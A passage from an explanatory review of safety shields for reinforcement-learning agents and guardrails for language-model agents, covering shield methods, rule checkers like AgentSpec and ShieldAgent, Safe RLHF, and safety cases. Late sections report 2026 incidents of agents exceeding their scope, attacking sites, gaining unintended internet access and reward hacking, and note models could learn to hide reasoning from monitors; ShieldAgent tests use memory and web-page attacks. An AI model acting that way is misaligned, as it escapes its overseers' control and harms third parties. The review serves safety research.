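A designer can instead estimate how often the sensor is wrong before the agent acts. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) use labelled examples to calculate a range for the probability of each sensor reading in each true state. As the agent acts, their shield tracks every probability distribution over the current state that fits the readings and these ranges. It permits an action only if the action is acceptable with at least a chosen probability under all of these distributions. The method requires the designer to know exactly how actions change the state.

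Suppose the drone initially thinks there is a 50% chance of a building ahead. Tests have shown that the camera misses between 1% and 10% of buildings and gives a false alarm for between 1% and 10% of empty cells. If the camera reports an empty cell, the chance of a building is then between 1% and 10%. A shield that requires 95% certainty blocks the move. If a second picture gives the same result, the worst case falls to

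$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9} = 1.2\%$$

and the shield permits the move. The drone has gained access to the cell by looking again instead of flying into it. This calculation requires the two errors to be independent, which they wouldn't be if there were dirt on the lens.

Carr and colleagues' shield for partly hidden states would never permit this move, because it tracks only which states are possible, not how likely they are. The camera can miss a building any number of times, so it always remains possible that a building is there. Scarbro and Mangal accept that this method is sound but find that it can be too cautious to use.

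A sensor can become less reliable than its tests suggested in two ways. First, the agent may start going to different places. A camera that is 99% accurate across the city may be much worse among glass towers, and a learner may start to spend most of its time there. Using separate error rates for each state avoids this problem. Second, the error rates themselves may change, for example because of fog. The ranges allow for some change, but the guarantee no longer holds if the true rates fall outside them.

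In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), the perception system gives the shield a set of states that is very likely to contain the true one. In a case study, this shield could make unsafe states less likely than did shields that assumed perfect perception. The paper notes that shields can leave an agent in a state where they permit no action. Scarbro and Mangal add that the guarantee behind such sets can fail when the agent's policy changes, as it does constantly during learning.

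In tests on four problems, including an aircraft that follows the centre line of a runway by camera, the paper's method improved safety over earlier shields. The version with the full guarantee works only on the smaller models. Another version needs less computation because it samples possible probabilities instead of covering them all, so it can handle larger models but lacks the same guarantee.

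### Looking beyond the next step

A probabilistic logic shield usually looks only one step ahead. Accelerating towards a green light may be safe now but leave the car too little room to stop when the light turns red. The designer can write several steps into the program, but the cost grows very quickly. Yang and colleagues measured it in *Pacman*:

| Steps ahead | Sensors needed | Size of the compiled program | Time to evaluate | Violations |
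|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | no result |

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, apply the shield to options, courses of several actions that the agent chooses as one unit. Let $p(s,a)$ be the program's estimate that a single action is safe, and let $\beta(s')$ be the probability that the option ends on reaching state $s'$. The probability that the whole option is safe is then

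$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,p(s,a)\,\big(\beta(s') + (1-\beta(s'))\,P(\text{safe} \mid s',o)\big)\Big]$$

where the average covers the actions the option may take and the states that may follow. Suppose an option takes three steps whose safety estimates are 1, 0.9 and 0.5. Working backwards, the last step has a safety of 0.5, the last two together have 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the whole option also has 0.45. A shield that looked one step ahead would give it a 1 at the start.

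The agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities to use this formula. A network called the safety critic estimates each option's safety, and after each step, training moves the estimate towards the value of the bracket, much as Q-learning updates its reward estimates. An option's safety doesn't depend on how often the agent chooses it, so the critic can learn from data collected under any policy over the options. The shield then reweights the options the same way it reweights single actions.

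Multiplying the estimates assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If camera images give a 90% probability at each of five steps that the same distant tower is out of the way, the product is 0.59, even though the five estimates share a single 10% chance of error. Long options could therefore look more dangerous than they are. This problem did not arise in Ascari and colleagues' tests, which used correct rules and noise-free sensors.

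The tests took place in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid, where the agent had to reach a goal. About half of the episodes took place during school time, when pedestrians made the shortest route unsafe. The large map also had a military zone that the agent was never allowed to enter. On a smaller map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous action, to imitate inertia. The designers supplied four options, each taking the agent to the next crossing in one direction.

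On the large map, an agent that learned its critic during training had 87% fewer violations than an unshielded agent with the same options, and 83% fewer than one with a Lagrangian penalty. Those two baselines were the only ones that reliably reached the goal. The one-step shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. An agent with a critic trained beforehand had almost no violations, but collecting the data to train that critic requires a safe place, such as a simulator.

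The 83% reduction still leaves many violations. The Lagrangian agent had 773 in its tuning runs, so 83% fewer would be about 130. With a stronger penalty, the Lagrangian agent had 206 violations but never reached the goal.

Nearly every method learned a good route on the smaller map, which makes the comparison there fairer. The option shield had 75% fewer violations than one-step shielding with a critic learned during training, and 98% fewer with a critic learned beforehand. The rules don't mention inertia, but the critic could learn its effects from what happened after each step. Experience can make up for some missing knowledge about motion, as long as the program can recognise a violation. If the program had no predicate for pedestrians, the critic would learn that driving into them is safe.

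### Learning the symbols

Some recent systems learn to recognise the symbols instead of relying on a separately trained sensor. The system in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) does this while the agent learns its task. The designer supplies the predicates, the preconditions of each action and the constraints that every valid state must satisfy. After each step, the system receives only a yes-or-no signal indicating whether the constraints were broken.

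In one task, the agent plays Sudoku with pictures of handwritten digits and isn't told which digit each picture shows. If it places a 1 and breaks a rule, it can infer that there was probably already a 1 in that row or column. A network estimates the probability of each possible board, and a logical circuit gives zero probability to impossible boards, such as one with a cell that contains both 1 and 2. The system then takes the most likely board and blocks every action whose precondition is false on that board.

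In five-by-five picture Sudoku, the agent committed a violation in 2.5% of training episodes, compared with 53.7% for the method by Yang and colleagues and 100% for PPO. When the task was to place ten queens on a chessboard so that none could attack another, the figures were 1.5%, 98.2% and 100%. Logical structure helped the agent learn from little data. In one test, after a single bad move, it learned to avoid four related moves, while an agent with a Lagrangian penalty learned to avoid only that move.

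Most of the violations came early, before the system had learned the symbols. It needs some violations as examples of broken constraints. These are harmless in Sudoku, but a robot would have to collect them elsewhere. Using only the most likely board also brings back the problem of rounding, since a 51% guess counts as certain. Han and colleagues leave unknown or incorrect constraints to future work.

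In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) learn predicates from photographs of real robots before any robot has to act on them. Experts write rules, such as "a robot must not hold scissors close to a person", and label whether each image satisfies the relevant rules. An existing detector finds the objects, and another network learns to judge whether predicates such as "holding" and "close to" apply. The predicates don't need their own labels, because training passes the error in each rule's result back to the predicates in that rule.

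These labels can be ambiguous. If an image violates the scissors rule, both conditions must be true, but if it satisfies the rule, the label doesn't show which condition is false. The training images therefore need enough variety to distinguish the two conditions.

The system, NEUPRO, judged safety correctly in 92% to 100% of test images, depending on the task, and in 92% when one model handled all seven tasks. Qwen3.5, a general model for images and text, was correct in 55% across all tasks, even with the rules in its prompt. NEUPRO could also reuse predicates with new objects and in new tasks. But the test sets were small, with five images for each predicate, and accuracy doesn't show how many of the errors were missed dangers. All the tests used still images, so they don't show how safely a robot would act with these predicates.

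Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the system can miss a danger if the detector overlooks an object or the experts leave out a rule or a relevant property. For example, holding a cup above a laptop is unsafe, but holding a towel there is fine, so the system needs information about which objects are hard. Like Han and colleagues' method, it can learn when a predicate is true, but people still have to choose the predicates and write the rules.

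### Repairing a rule

A program can sometimes revise the rules themselves. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses a restricted form of temporal logic that separates assumptions about the environment from guarantees about the agent. In the paper's main example, an agent controls a pump in a mine. It must run the pump when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and switch it off when there is methane, to prevent an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together.

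If they do, no action satisfies both guarantees, and the original shield's behaviour is undefined. The repair works as follows:

1. A monitor detects that the assumption is false and pauses the agent.
2. A program that learns logical rules weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened.
3. Another program checks whether a controller can still meet all the guarantees.
4. If none can, the first program weakens the guarantees too. It might, for example, require pumping only when there is no methane.
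5. The system computes a new shield from the revised rules.

In tests on the mine pump and *Seaquest*, the agents obeyed the rules perfectly and earned almost the highest possible reward. But obeying a rule is less evidence of safety if the program has just weakened that rule. Logic can show that the two guarantees conflict, but it can't determine whether a flood is worse than an explosion. Pausing may not be safe, since the water can keep rising.

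This method can correct an assumption that events contradict, but not one that is too cautious. If the designer of the water tank overestimates the maximum inflow, no reading contradicts the assumption, so the repair never starts. Sensor errors can also cause a wrong repair. The monitor can't distinguish a false methane alarm while the water is high from a broken assumption, so the program could weaken a rule that was right.

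## Do these methods carry over to language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as running code, clicking a button on a web page or sending an email. The model writes each action as text, and other software carries it out. Developers also train these agents by reinforcement learning, so the same conflict between exploration and safety arises. But a shield needs information that is much harder to supply for an office assistant than for a drone.

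The drone chose among four directions, but a language-model agent writes its commands in tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token commands. A shield can't list all the safe ones, so it has to check each command when the agent proposes it.

The designer of the water tank could also state how an open valve might change the water level within a second. Nobody can write a reliable abstraction of this kind for the internet, where the effect of submitting a form depends on other people's software. Without such an abstraction, a program can't search backwards from a breach to find the actions that make it unavoidable.

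People also disagree about which actions are harmful. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of an agent that adjusts doses of medicine by itself, which a hospital might forbid but a research lab might allow.

### Rules written by hand

AgentSpec is a small language for writing rules that a program checks while an agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. For example, a rule for a household robot triggers when the robot is about to pour something. If the target isn't on a list of things allowed to get wet, such as houseplants, the rule stops the robot.

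The conditions are predicates written as ordinary computer functions. If all of them hold, AgentSpec can stop the agent, ask the user for permission or carry out a prepared action instead. It can also report the violation to the language model and ask for another plan. AgentSpec therefore works much like a post-posed shield, but it doesn't calculate what could happen later, so it lacks a shield's guarantee that the agent can always stay safe.

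Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions from an existing benchmark. The agent wrote a program in 422 cases, and hand-written rules flagged 333 of these programs. In two of the benchmark's categories, none of the programs contained the flaw the instructions asked for. The rules flagged 91% of the programs in the other categories, but the researchers then judged 17% of the flagged programs to be harmless and let them run.

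Without rules, the household robot, which ran in a simulator, carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, a relative drop of about 7%. The researchers wrote the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of risks, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the rules would work on unfamiliar hazards.

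OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules for the robot from a few examples. The paper reports that these rules stopped 95.56% of risky cases, but it also gives a recall of 70.96%. Recall normally means the share of risky cases that the rules catch, so the two figures are hard to reconcile. If the recall figure is right, the rules missed about 29% of risky cases.

Some of o1's rules were too strict and others too loose, and a drone's shield can fail in the same two ways. One rule banned pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant. Another was meant to keep unsuitable objects off the stove but didn't cover a kettle full of wine.

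### Rules taken from policy documents

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, start from existing documents, such as company handbooks or the EU's AI Act. Their system turns these into rules and applies them as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, extracts individual policies and translates them into linear temporal logic.
2. It rewrites vague rules so that their predicates refer to something observable, and merges duplicates. Human experts can correct the result.
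3. When an agent proposes an action, such as deleting data, the system retrieves the rules for that kind of action.
4. Language models and other tools examine the agent's history and its current surroundings to decide which predicates are true.
5. A program checks each rule, and the system combines the results into a decision.

The extracted rules may be wrong or differ in importance, so each one has a learned weight $\theta_r$. The system compares two situations, one where the agent takes the action and one where it doesn't. The probability of each is proportional to

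$$\exp\Big(\sum_{r \text{ satisfied}} \theta_r\Big)$$

Suppose only one rule applies and the action would break it. If the rule's weight is 2, the probabilities are 12% with the action and 88% without it. If the weight is 0.1, they are 48% and 52%. A designer who tolerates a drop of 10 percentage points would block the action in the first case and permit it in the second. The system can therefore permit an action that breaks a rule, unlike an absolute shield.

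Chen and colleagues tested the system on recorded runs from six web environments. They produced the unsafe runs by attacking a web agent, either through its memory or through the pages it visited. The ranges in this table cover both kinds of attack:

| Checker | Correct verdicts | Safe runs flagged | Broken rules found | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all policies at once | 73–76% | 7–8% | 32% | 6–7 |
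| GPT-4o, one rule at a time | 82% | 15–18% | 69–75% | 75–80 |
| ShieldAgent | 90–92% | 4–6% | 88–93% | 31–34 |

ShieldAgent did less well with a live agent. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the share of successful tasks that complied with the policies rose from 23% to 51%, so almost half still broke a policy. This may be because ShieldAgent only gave the agent feedback in this test, and the agent could respond badly to it. The figures leave out tasks the agent failed to complete, so they don't show how much legitimate work ShieldAgent prevented.

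AgentSpec and ShieldAgent both filter the actions of a trained model without training it further. A developer could keep such a checker in place during reinforcement learning, but it would have to handle many more unusual actions than in these tests. The agent might also learn to exploit the checker's mistakes.

### Training with a limit on harm

Other methods build safety into the training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

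Dai and colleagues changed this procedure in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and used them to train a reward model $r$ and a cost model $c$. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the language model $\pi$ then has to solve

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,[c(x,y)] \le d$$

This is the objective of a constrained MDP, with harm as the cost and $d$ as the budget. Training uses PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. As in any constrained MDP, the limit applies only to the average, so the model can meet it and still give some harmful answers.

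Several later methods try to strengthen this limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet the limit, and proposes a test that does so with high confidence. RAD, a 2026 method, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

Other papers try to make training more stable. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) criticises Safe RLHF for adjusting the language model and the multiplier at the same time, and handles the objectives in separate steps. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multipliers but changes the updates so that the final policy provably converges. Ordinary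 updates can instead keep switching between policies, like the driver who alternated between the fast and slow roads.

Like the rule checkers, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged. It balances reward against cost while the model writes its answer.

Only one of these methods directly addresses exploration. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies training that runs slightly changed versions of a policy and uses people's judgements to decide how to improve it. A changed version might exceed the harm limit even when the original doesn't. The paper proves that, with high probability, its algorithm keeps both within the limit. The algorithm never observes the amount of harm directly, only people's noisy yes-or-no verdicts on the answers.

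All of the training methods limit harm as measured by people's judgements or a learned cost model. They don't enforce explicit rules, and they can't block an individual action once training ends. A developer could add a rule checker to one of them, but the checker would still have no model of each action's consequences.

### Agents that went beyond their task in 2026

In 2026, several agents acted outside their permitted scope during training, testing or internal use. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described unwanted actions by a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI's earlier tests had not detected these actions. The company paused access to the model, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

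The same month, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that other agents went beyond their instructions while searching government websites that summer. In one case, they found public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

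On 20 September, an agent in a training run gained internet access it wasn't meant to have. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which summarizes OpenAI's account.

The published evidence doesn't point to a single cause for these incidents. One of the lessons in OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack concerns reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. OpenAI also warns that persistence can make misaligned behaviour worse. However, reward hacking isn't necessarily exploration, because the agent may be repeating something that earned reward earlier in training.

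Willison (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, quotes OpenAI's account of another incident, in which a model attacked a real website simply because it mistook the site for part of a test. The test had internet access by mistake, and its fictional target had the same name as the website.

Reward seeking therefore probably contributed to some of the incidents, but it is still unclear whether the agent in the September training run was exploring for reward.

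### Safety cases for training runs

Developers can't yet offer the kind of proof a shield provides when the agent is a language model. OpenAI has instead proposed safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. It describes full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because the complex behaviour that comes with new abilities makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

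Some proposed safeguards concern the reward. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should avoid rewarding reward hacks and tune their automated graders to penalise them. But the graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because the model could then learn to hide its intentions from the separate systems that monitor this reasoning.

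Other safeguards control whether a training run may continue. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that frontier models should train without live internet access. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training because it is less certain at that stage that a model will behave as intended.

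Isolation limits what a mistaken action can affect, so developers don't need a model of the whole internet. But the agent can't learn from live websites, which may leave it less prepared for them. OpenAI tests the isolation by having its strongest models try to break out of it.

Monitoring usually acts later than a shield. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. A stop like this can prevent further harm, but not the action that set off the alarm. A safety case therefore has to show that isolation will contain whatever the agent does before someone stops it.

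OpenAI later proposed industry-wide standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before their models crossed each capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether developers can still monitor the models, which OpenAI says becomes harder as models grow more capable. The proposal does not specify how to enforce these limits.
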